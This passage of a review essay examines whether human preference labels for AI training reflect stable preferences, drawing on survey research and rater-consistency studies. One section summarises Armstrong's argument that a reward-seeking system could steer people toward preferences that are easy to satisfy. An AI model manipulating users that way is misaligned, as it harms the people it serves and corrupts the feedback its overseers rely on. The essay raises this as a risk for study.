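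Whether people seem to reward the qualities they say they value depends on how those qualities are measured. When Chen and colleagues measured the seven qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content, people who gave a quality higher priority rewarded it by only 0.08 points more on average, indistinguishable from zero. When they instead used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer, the figure was 0.93. It fell to about zero when they paired each priority with the wrong quality. So people who said they cared about factual answers tended to favor models that others found factual. Part of the apparent gap between what people said they valued and what they rewarded came from crude measures of what "factual" means to a reader.

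People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but the relative importance people gave to the seven qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave length. A developer who wants to know how long an answer should be probably has to ask about length.

The evidence for the constructed account is mixed. People gave more weight to length when they wrote longer prompts or discussed controversial topics, which is consistent with deciding its importance afresh each time. But some people also seemed to reward length consistently more than others, and the order of the survey items moved the importance ratings by at most 1.4 points. The study wasn't designed to settle the question. It measured priorities only once and didn't randomly vary the type of question, so a mismatch could come from poor self-knowledge or poor measurement as well as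 from construction. The other participants' impressions covered only answers that someone had chosen, and models that scored well on one quality usually scored well on all of them. The models date from late 2023 and had a limit on answer length, and the researchers added the comparison of different measures after writing their analysis plan.

### Values that a machine could shape

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment, thinks that effects like these are a problem for any system meant to learn human values and act on them. He starts from a 1950 poll of Americans. When pollsters began by asking whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then said the same about American journalists in the Soviet Union. With the order reversed, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% supported the communist ones. Armstrong says it is a mistake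 to ask which answer revealed people's real values. He thinks some respondents had firm views about press freedom or national security, but most held mild versions of both, and the first question brought one of them to mind. He calls such values underdetermined, and views on issues that don't exist yet even more so, since nobody has had to fit those issues into a moral outlook.

If chance events determine what people come to value, a capable system can determine it by arranging those events. Suppose a system is rewarded for satisfying human preferences, and people form some of those preferences in response to what it shows them. It can then get more reward by steering people toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. Banning the system from learning from anything that could influence people wouldn't solve this, because their values would stay underdetermined and the system would have no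 definite target. Armstrong concludes that someone has to choose a procedure for settling the open questions, and that this choice itself depends on values. For example, people might want different things when drunk and when sober, and they will probably be sober when they decide whether to count both sets of wishes.

The argument is weakest where it moves from polls to manipulation. A question that shifts answers about foreign journalists by 37 points might not change someone's view on whether to betray a friend, and Armstrong himself expects core values to shift much less. But a system could still gain by influencing small judgments on which people have no firm view, and these are common in preference data.

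### Which preferences people construct, and what they are worth

Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He does not claim that people construct every preference. Someone who can't stand licorice doesn't weigh anything up when offered some. In the publisher's summary of Lichtenstein and Slovic's later collection, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, the question is likewise whether people must "sometimes" build their preferences on the spot. In political science, Zaller has since acknowledged that the model of opinion in his 1992 book leaves out attitudes that are harder to shape.

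The reversal rates don't show how often ordinary judgments depend on the question. To produce reversals, Lichtenstein and Slovic picked bets of nearly equal value, one with a high chance of winning and the other with a much larger prize. If they had offered a 99% chance of $4 against a 33% chance of $5, people would presumably have chosen the safe bet and priced it higher too. Similarly, a rater comparing a sound answer with a garbled one would presumably favor the sound one however the question was asked.

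A preference can still have value if someone formed it while answering. Lichtenstein and Slovic say that we need not call the people in their experiments irrational, since rough methods save effort and usually lead to acceptable results. Slovic gives the example of a patient who arrives at a clinic with no preference about her treatment and has to decide. Two patients in the same condition may reasonably reach opposite decisions. Slovic considers a patient's decision legitimate if she has thought about her reasons, and he suggests that having those reasons may help her accept the outcome.

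Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response in labels, and constructed preferences are only one of them. A label that records a constructed preference is more useful to a developer when the question closely resembles the situation in which people will use the assistant. The woman whose sister has gone silent will probably read a single answer, without a second one beside it to make it look cold or impractical.

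## The view that elicitation should help people form their preferences

Slovic's undecided patient can leave the clinic with a decision and reasons for it. How well the clinic served her depends on how she reached that decision, such as whether someone explained the options and asked what mattered to her. Some researchers think that people who collect preferences should judge their methods the same way. If she had no preference beforehand, they can't check her answer against one, but they can still ask whether the procedure helped her form a view she would stand by.

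### Building a value instead of uncovering it

The idea comes from environmental economics. A court may need to know what a polluted wetland was worth, including to people who never visit it, and no market sets a price. Economists therefore ask people what they would pay to protect it, a method called contingent valuation. The answers can be strange. Toronto residents said they would pay almost as much to preserve fishing in one small area of Ontario as in all the province's lakes. In another study, 35% of respondents either refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air or answered zero while reporting elsewhere that they valued it highly.

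Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that people can care strongly about nature without having a dollar figure in mind. They describe a 1979 experiment in which people judged how many times as serious a death from each of 34 causes was as a standard loss to society. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other, but both groups gave almost the same multipliers. They rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 and 0.89 times the standard, which implies a cost of $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. The groups largely agreed on which deaths were worse, but the dollar value of each death depended on the standard the experimenters chose.

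If the figure doesn't exist until someone asks for it, a survey has to work partly as a tutorial. Gregory and colleagues say its designers should act as architects who build a value rather than archaeologists who dig one up. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, take up the comparison and call for a "building code". Their code describes faults that can occur while people construct a preference and offers guidelines for reducing them. Gregory and colleagues had already proposed some concrete rules:

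- Break the question into the qualities people care about. Designers should find out beforehand what those are, because a booklet full of facts about a project may leave out what matters to readers.
- Ask in a form that people will answer. Someone who refuses to say what she would pay for clean air may be willing to say what it is worth in money.
- Leave out what shouldn't count. Gregory and colleagues suspect that the sum people would pay to restore a damaged habitat depends strongly on whether a natural cause or a chemical company they detest did the damage, but the culprit is legally irrelevant to the value of the habitat.

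The last rule depends on the purpose of the survey. Someone who wants to predict a public vote on the repairs should leave the company in, because voters will have it in mind. Payne and colleagues also say that the code must distinguish prediction from design. Likewise, AI developers who want to predict which answer users will reward should let flattery influence the labels as it influences users, but those deciding how the assistant ought to answer may want to keep flattery out.

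For the valuation itself, Gregory and colleagues propose multiattribute utility theory, a method from decision analysis in which people judge each quality separately, decide how much it counts, and add up the results. The rater in the sister example gave answer A 8 out of 10 for kindness and 5 for usefulness, and answer B 7 and 9. If kindness gets a share $w$ of the weight and usefulness gets the rest, A wins only when

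$$8w + 5(1-w) > 7w + 9(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.8$$

When she chose A because it was kinder, she didn't have to consider whether kindness deserved more than four-fifths of the weight. An interviewer can show her that figure and ask. She may insist that kindness deserves more than that in a family quarrel, or she may switch to B. The developer then knows what her preference is based on, which a click on A would not have shown.

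### Shoppers who don't yet know what they want

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) apply the idea to AI agents in *Beyond expert users*. Shopping agents usually ask clarifying questions on the assumption that the user knows what she wants. But someone buying her first hiking boots can't say how deep the tread should be if she has never thought about tread. The researchers argue that an agent should sometimes show examples or explain something before expecting an answer.

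They tested this on 25 people, recruited by word of mouth and mostly young, who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person answered a question about each of ten features: price, gender, style, belt or tie, shoulder style, collar, placement of graphics, material, color and neckline. They could state a preference in their own words, say they didn't care, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. People who asked for help saw some example sweaters or a short explanation that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written, and then answered again. The researchers counted a preference as newly formed if the person wrote anything in the answer box this second time.

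Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants wrote down a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they had asked for an explanation. They needed help with different features, and gender was the only feature to which everyone gave the same kind of response.

These results suggest that a direct question often comes too early, but they don't show whether the examples helped participants form preferences or steered their answers. If most of the example sweaters had V-necks, a participant who then wrote "V-neck" would count as a success whether she had discovered that she liked V-necks or had repeated what she saw most often. Someone who typed a word just to get to the next page would also count. A participant who looked at several belts and concluded that she didn't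 care would not count as having formed a preference, although "I don't care" counted as a settled view when people gave it at the start. The researchers could have tested for steering by showing randomly chosen groups different examples and comparing their answers, or by asking people again after they had worn the sweater for a month.

Saracay and colleagues also built a model of such users and a benchmark based on it. Each simulated user has a target item, which a real person had bought or rated highly, and her preferences are that item's features. At first she is aware of only a few of them. The agent makes her aware of others by asking, showing or explaining, depending on the feature. This is closer to Plott's hypothesis that people discover preferences they already have than to constructing preferences, as the researchers describe it, because the target item settles every answer before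 the conversation begins. An agent can leave this user unaware of some features or describe the items badly, but it can't change what she wants, so the benchmark can't penalize an agent for steering people's preferences.

It does show how little the tested agents taught their users. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the complete preferences from the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had up to five turns to help the user become aware of them, the user ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. The five models asked many questions but typically gave no explanations. When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

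### Raters who learn the algorithm's rule

A developer can use explanations and practice to make labels easier to learn from, whether or not the rater benefits. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues set out to do this openly in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They try to change only how raters turn what they care about into labels, so that the labels fit the formula the algorithm assumes.

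Participants in the study learned a game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants then compared pairs of short routes, and an algorithm had to infer the point values from their choices alone. Most such algorithms assume that people prefer the route that earns more points. People may instead judge routes by regret, which is the number of points the driver's decisions gave up compared with the best possible play.

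Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination, and each route shows three moves. On the left-hand route it drives away from the destination and picks up two coins, earning −1. On the right-hand route it drives straight toward the destination and earns −3. Someone who counts points prefers the left. But the left-hand route leaves the vehicle eight moves away, where it can finish with at most 41 points. It could have finished with 45, so the route's regret is 4. The right-hand route has no regret. The Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a person picks the left-hand route if it uses points, and about 2% if it uses regret. If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes they count points, it may infer from their labels that coins are bad.

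The researchers tried three ways to get people to follow one rule or the other. In one experiment, they showed each route's points or regret beside it without telling people to use the figure. In another, they taught people to calculate it, let them practice with feedback, and changed the question on the screen to match. In the last, they only reworded the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for points) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

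They also ran two follow-ups. One trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a different game about a spaceship. The other added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. This allowed a third rule, expected gain, which counts the points earned along the route and the prospects at its end, including the effects of luck. The question used for this rule was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

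| Change | Rule | People (changed/control) | Did labels fit the rule better? | Did the algorithm learn better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed | Points | 39/42 | Yes (1% level) | Yes |
| Figures displayed | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (1% level) | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10/10 | Yes (1% level) | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (1% level) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Points | 10/10 | Yes (1% level) | Yes |
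| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| New wording | Points | 9/9 | Yes (5% level) | Yes |
| New wording | Regret | 9/9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| New wording, random tunnels | Expected gain | 10/10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| New wording, random tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

Displaying the figures and training people had clear effects, while rewording the question had small ones. The wording for expected gain unintentionally moved labels significantly toward regret. The significance levels overstate the evidence from the smaller experiments, because the tests treat every label as a separate observation even though only nine or ten people in each group produced them all.

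The algorithm did not always learn more from labels that fit the rule better. When people learned to count points, their labels followed the rule more closely, yet the algorithm learned worse point values from them than from the control group's labels. In the spaceship game, labels from people trained on regret fit that rule no better than the control group's did, but the algorithm learned more from them. A developer who checks only how well labels fit the rule could therefore choose the worse dataset.

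A developer also learns little about what raters value from a better fit. The researchers could check the algorithm's conclusions because they had set the point values themselves, and nobody can do that for a letter to a silent sister. If a developer trained raters to pick the longer answer, their labels would fit a model of length almost perfectly, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the raters liked long answers. In the spaceship game, untrained people already followed the regret rule more closely than trained people followed the points rule. Training on points therefore moved labels toward a formula that described people's own way of judging less well than the regret rule did.

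### Asking people for their values instead

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had earlier proposed asking people to put their values into words instead of comparing answers. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that matter to people for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, which is a practical criterion, but she may also want a place where they can talk intimately, which is a value in this sense.

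In moral graph elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about what an AI model should consider when it answers a particular request. The researchers used three deliberately divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. The interviews produce short descriptions called values cards. One participant wanted the model to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another wanted it to help her find people with more life experience. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser for that request, and their votes link the cards into a graph that a developer could use as a training target.

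In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair even if others had not voted their own value the wisest. Participants also said they had a better idea afterward of what mattered to them. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top without the researchers deciding in advance who the experts were.

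Those are good signs that people accept the process, and acceptance matters if the result will guide a model that many people use. But a participant would probably leave with a clearer idea of her values whether the chatbot had helped her recognize one she already held, helped her form a new one, or suggested one that sounded wise. A developer can't determine from approval ratings which of these happened.

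### Limits on how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the premise that no one can ask people for their preferences, or build a system that they use for long, without influencing what they want. They assume that preferences have several layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, that they change over time, and that people construct them through interaction. The task they set for developers is to control that influence. In their model, a person's preferences $\theta_t$ and beliefs $b_t$ change along with the state of the world $x_t$:

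$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is what the AI system does and $m_t$ is how it presents information, frames options or asks for input. The system learns to choose $a_t$, while designers and institutions choose $m_t$, so the formula separates the designers' influence from the algorithm's.

Kanwal and Tran want a system to serve a person's well-being within five limits. It should not set her layers of preference against each other, produce results she would later reject, shift her preferences too far or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

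Kanwal and Tran measure how far a person's preferences have shifted by comparing them with the preferences she would have had under some baseline. Suppose the rater in the sister example would have kept giving kindness 0.8 of the weight. After each of three rounds of questions about her reasons, she gives it 0.75, then 0.65, then 0.5. The gaps from the baseline are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, which add up to 0.5. If the developer allows a total of 0.6 and a gap of at most 0.2 at any time, the total is acceptable but the last gap is too large. Yet a good tutorial might have the same effect on someone who had never thought about usefulness. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context, and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. For raters, the baseline would also have to allow for criteria drift, the changes in standards that grading itself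 causes.

Their test of later approval has a different weakness. An outcome passes if the person endorses it according to the preferences she has at the end, which the system has helped to shape, so a procedure that changed her enough could always pass. This is a strong reason to combine the test with a limit on influence, as they do. They reject the safer-looking rule that a system must do at least as well as inaction by every preference a person might have, because inaction always satisfies it and following it would often mean doing nothing.

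### The designer's influence on the answer

The main objection to all these proposals is that whoever designs the procedure partly decides the result. Suppose the developer gives kindness and usefulness equal weight, so that B beats A by 8 to 6.5. A colleague then adds a third quality, respect for the sister's privacy, on which the rater gives A 9 and B 3. With equal weights, A now wins by 7.3 to 6.3. The rater judged every quality sincerely, and nobody misled or pressured her, but adding privacy to the list reversed the result. The rule about leaving out what shouldn't count gives designers similar power, because someone has to decide that a company's carelessness is irrelevant, whatever the respondents think.

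Kanwal and Tran reply that no design is neutral. The game experiments support them, since even the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" led to answers that fit one rule better than another. A designer who declines to help people therefore still influences them. But some designers have more to gain from a particular answer. A shop would like customers to come to prefer expensive wool, and a developer would like labels that are easy to learn from. In a lawsuit over a wetland, the polluter has good reason to challenge a survey that increases what it must pay, but raters usually have no one to challenge the instructions on their behalf.

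Designers can at least disclose their rules. Kanwal and Tran consider disclosing such choices a central purpose of their framework, and Klingefjord and colleagues want outsiders to be able to inspect the values behind a model. They criticize ordinary RLHF because a few contractors make the comparisons, following instructions from even fewer employees, and because it is hard to trace how a given comparison affected the model. Disclosure lets critics point out that privacy is missing from the list, but it doesn't settle whether privacy belongs there. Disclosure can also change the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted.

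Designers can also compare several procedures and trust the results that stay consistent across them. In the 1979 experiment, the ranking of causes of death stayed consistent when the standard changed a hundredfold, but the dollar values did not, so a policymaker could use only the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel's method applies a similar test to choices. Differences between procedures may also be informative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets under different rules, since one question can establish that winning a lottery is better than losing it and another that buying the ticket was a bad decision. But the comparison is only as good as the range of procedures. If one team writes every version and never thinks of privacy, all the versions may yield B.

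The remaining reply is to ask people later whether they endorse the result. This is more convincing if they also see what a rival procedure would have produced. The developer could show the rater who chose B the list that includes privacy, give her a week to think about it, and let her keep or change her answer. If most people settle on the same answer whichever list they started from, the choice of list mattered little. If each group defends the answer it was led to, their endorsement can't show which list was better, and the developer must choose on other grounds.

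## Do raters have an opinion before they are asked?

How much help a rater needs to form a preference depends on what she had in mind before anyone asked. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to find this out. They began by asking the same people the same question again.

### Stable people, random people and vague questions

Researchers at the University of Michigan asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Philip Converse, a political scientist there, analyzed the answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Their party loyalty was much steadier.

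Converse found that on most issues he could predict people's 1960 answers as well from their 1956 answers as from their 1958 answers. This suggests that they weren't simply changing their minds, because then their answers would have drifted further apart with time. If 65% of people are on their original side after two years, and they keep changing at that rate, only about 55% should be on their original side after four.

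To explain this, he divided the public into people whose opinion never moved and people who had no opinion and answered at random. If a share $s$ of people have a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side in any two interviews is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

however far apart the interviews are. Agreement of 65% would mean that 30% of people had an opinion. The model fit best on a rather dry question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

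Christopher Achen objected in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that unreliable questions would produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion, but the question is so vague that people give the answer matching their opinion only with probability $q$. The share who take the same side twice is then $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 65% when $q$ is about 0.77. After correcting for this unreliability, Achen estimated that people's underlying attitudes were very stable. He also found that education and interest in politics explained little of the error, so he blamed the questions rather than the public.

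A simplified case, with two equally popular answers, shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart:

| Result | 30% have a fixed opinion, 70% answer at random | Everyone has an opinion and reports it correctly 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same side in two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Same side in three interviews | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| People who switched sides between the first two interviews and kept their new side in the third | 50% | 50% |
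| Same side in four interviews | 39% | 36% |
| Same side in ten interviews | 30% | 8% |

With three interviews, the two explanations predict exactly the same results. Their predictions differ clearly only after many more interviews, and by then people might remember their earlier answers.

The difference matters to anyone who uses the totals. Suppose 59% of people choose answer A. If Converse is right, it could be that 30% of people have an opinion, four-fifths of them favor A, and the rest are guessing. If Achen is right, everyone has an opinion and about two-thirds favor A. Zaller and Feldman's later idea, that people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, falls between the two.

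### Opinions about a law that never existed

Researchers can also catch people answering without an opinion by asking about something that doesn't exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third of people gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion on the matter, a tenth or fewer gave one.

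The *Washington Post* repeated the question in a national poll in 1995, and about four in ten people gave an opinion. The share rose to a little over half when interviewers added that President Clinton, or the Republicans in Congress, wanted to repeal the act. In Britain, *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith, 2010) found that only 10% to 15% of people gave opinions on invented bills. The share of people who answer such questions varies, and a hint about who is on which side seems to be enough to raise it.

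These people may have had something in mind. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran similar experiments around 1980 with real bills that almost nobody had heard of. They concluded that many people guess what a bill is about and answer sensibly based on that guess. For example, someone who hears of a Monetary Control Bill may assume it is meant to curb inflation and support it. Her answer reflects her attitude to inflation, even though it is worthless as a judgment of the bill.

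Ghafouri and colleagues cite evidence that offering a "don't know" option changes survey results dramatically, but it may not improve them. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Jon Krosnick and colleagues, 2002) found that people with less education were especially likely to choose the option, and that more people chose it late in a questionnaire. Offering it didn't make the remaining answers more consistent over time. Krosnick and colleagues suspected that it let some people skip the work of reporting opinions they had. Raters would presumably be more tempted to do this, since they may have hundreds of items to get through and are paid the same whatever they answer.

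### Ties and missing buttons

Raters who have no opinion often can't report that. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so they have to favor one answer. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider had no "not applicable" option, although participants did have one when they rated particular qualities after the conversation, such as how well written an answer was.

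*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, gives an idea of how often raters would decline to choose if they could. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had earlier asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal memories they had supplied, and the other didn't. The scale had five positions, with "about the same" in the middle. The researchers had used a language model to pick, from about 100 pairs per person, the 15 in which memory made the most substantial difference. Even so, 148 (18%) of the 821 judgments they kept after quality checks were ties, all of which would have been recorded as preferences if the scale had no middle position.

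A tie is still ambiguous. The rater may have found the answers equally good, found them good in ways she couldn't weigh against each other, or not cared. Treating the tie as an even split in training is right only in the first case. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "no opinion" would distinguish these cases, although tired raters could also choose "no opinion" to avoid comparing the answers.

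### Four kinds of label

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four kinds by what produced them. They write a rater's hidden preference between two outputs as $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 if she prefers one of them and $\varnothing$ if she has no preference. A single label can't show that she has no preference, so they compare repeated answers. If the rater changes her answer to the same item, they suspect a non-attitude. If she changes it when the wording changes, they suspect that she constructed her preference from the wording.

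They tried this on PRISM, where they looked for cases in which one person had scored nearly identical exchanges. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then kept only the pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it were all the same. That left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points, which they classified by hand:

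| Kind of label | What produced it | How they would treat it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference and answered anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | The rater put a judgment together from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread or misunderstood the task | Fix the interface or screen raters | 4 (9%) |
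| Genuine preference | The rater had a real attitude, though not yet a settled one in this case | Train on it | 1 (2%) |

One example of a non-attitude involves a chatbot that answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" One rater scored this reply 10, 50 and 100. An example of a constructed preference involves a chatbot that refused to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. A rater scored the refusal 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

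### How much the PRISM cases can show

The 57% is a share of the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores disagreed, not of all labels or all repeated labels. They acknowledge that the exercise can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. The 19.9% is also hard to interpret, because the answers were exactly the same in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the other 71, raters may have been responding to a difference between the answers.

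The rate also depends heavily on which pairs they count. When they checked their results at other similarity thresholds, they used a much larger pool. At the original threshold, this pool contained 43,933 PRISM pairs, and 55% of them were inconsistent. They call the pool wider but don't explain what they added. Each opening prompt in PRISM brought up to four answers, so the pool may include different answers to the same prompt, which raters have good reason to score differently.

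Ghafouri and colleagues classified cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about that type of content, and they decided that nobody could about a greeting. They therefore classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases and none of the other 18. They treat this pattern as evidence that their categories capture something real, but their method made it likely from the start. They are most worried about moral and political judgments, but only four of the 44 cases concerned such matters, and they classified none of those as a non-attitude.

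A greeting's score can also vary because participants scored each opening answer beside those of other models. A rater who gives the best answer 100 and scores the others relative to it might give "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 100 beside three clumsy greetings and 10 beside three livelier ones, even though her taste in greetings hasn't changed. The slider also hid the number from participants, to avoid anchoring, so a rater who wanted to repeat an earlier score would have had to find its position by eye. Kirk and colleagues accept that scoring answers on a scale is more demanding than choosing between them and adds some noise.

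Later in a conversation, participants scored two answers that the same model had generated, with some randomness, from the same prompt. A model can easily produce the same text twice when a user has only said thank you. Ghafouri and colleagues describe their repeats as separate occasions, but some may have been identical answers on the same screen. One user thanked the model for its advice and gave the same reply, which mentioned tips on investing, scores of both 100 and 50. It seems unlikely that this person typed the same thanks in two conversations and got the same reply.

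Giving different scores to identical answers on one screen would still be odd, but it wouldn't show that an opinion had changed over time. Four of the researchers' nine PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50. The raters may have meant "neither good nor bad", or, if the slider started in the middle, they may never have moved it.

Ghafouri and colleagues open their full paper with the claim that labels often do not reflect genuine preferences. In the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, they say only that their framework raises the question of whether developers are treating noise as signal. The PRISM cases support this weaker version better than the stronger one.

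### The same request in different words

In a more controlled setting, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, with a different random order for each person. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts. They found seven pairs and judged that three of them were the same request in different words. On those three pairs, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points.

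That average hides a large difference between the pairs:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

People were consistent about the harmless question. The two app prompts had nearly the same average score because some people found the first more harmful, others found the second more harmful, and the differences roughly canceled out. On the reactor prompts, many raters shifted in the same direction. One prompt asked how to override the controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knows little about reactors might think maximizing power is a normal engineering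 goal. The wording affected the label, but a rater who misunderstood a technical phrase may still have a firm opinion about sabotaging reactors.

The prompts may also be less equivalent than they look. To create them, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, of each of several thousand requests. They kept at most two versions of any request, so some of the similar pairs may be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm. The app prompts differ in substance, since one rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other asks for detailed steps. One researcher judged all seven pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would strengthen the result.

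In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues decided that one prompt was more harmful, and they read the 31 clear reversals as likely non-attitudes. Eleven of these reversals came from two questions about objects that people use to injure themselves. The writer of one question explained that she wanted to avoid the risks, which the researchers thought should make her question less harmful. But a rater might reasonably worry more about her, because the explanation suggests that she is asking about herself.

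They also tested whether each rater's scores had any structure by comparing the spread of scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random groups of prompts. Scores usually varied less within themes, and there was no separate cluster of raters who seemed to answer at random. A developer is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by removing a few bad raters. This doesn't refute Converse, who thought that people could have opinions on some issues and not on others. However, someone who scores every privacy prompt 90 without reading it will look very consistent by this measure. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

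### The same answers three days later

The study of chatbots with memories included a simpler retest. Ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had better grounds for an opinion than a contractor judging answers to someone else's. Even so, when they had called an answer much better, they did not prefer it the second time in about a quarter of cases.

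The retest covered only 75 judgments. If they were independent, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the range should be wider because only ten people made them. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. A person who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would presumably count as inconsistent too, although that is a small change. Some questions may also have stopped mattering to the people who asked them. One participant in the study had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day, and would have had no use for either answer three days later.

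The researchers nevertheless considered slight preferences too unreliable for testing their reward model, so they used 291 strong ones. The model predicted 72.8% of these correctly. They describe this as approaching the 73.9% at which people agreed with themselves, as if that rate were close to the most a model could achieve. But the limit depends on why people disagree with themselves. Leaving ties aside, suppose that 48% of strong judgments came from fixed preferences and the rest were coin flips. People would then agree with themselves 73.9% of the time, and no model could predict their judgments more accurately. If every judgment instead came from a preference that people report correctly 85% of the time, they would agree with themselves about as often, but a model could reach 85%. Data from ten people answering twice can't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

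### What asking again can establish

A rater who changes her answer may still have had an opinion. She may like both options almost equally, so that a small distraction decides between them. She may care a great deal and be torn, as people can be when researchers repeatedly ask them which of two patients should get a kidney. Or she may know exactly what she thinks but be unsure what the question means. A rater who lacks an opinion in Converse's sense is in none of these positions, but her changed answer looks the same as theirs.

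A rater who never changes her answer may still have had no opinion about the outputs. Someone who distrusts the government could support repealing the Public Affairs Act, a law that doesn't exist, every time a pollster called. Likewise, a rater who can't follow two explanations of a tax rule may always choose the one with more headings. She might also repeat her last choice because she remembers it.

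Ghafouri and colleagues still recommend some repetition because it is cheap. A developer could repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to estimate the consistency of a whole dataset but not to judge individuals. If the developer removed anyone who repeated their original choice on fewer than 14 of 20 comparisons, someone clicking at random would still pass about 6% of the time, and about half of raters as consistent as those in the three-day retest would fail.

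A developer could also borrow the idea of the Public Affairs Act and occasionally show raters two identical answers, on a scale that lets them report a tie. A rater who calls one much better can't be responding to a difference between them. If many raters did this, the developer would know that people will report a clear preference even when there is nothing to prefer. If nearly everyone chose the tie, raters who reported a preference between two different answers would at least have seen a difference that mattered to them at the time. PRISM may already contain accidental tests of this kind.

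## Do suggestions written by a model pull judgments toward the model?

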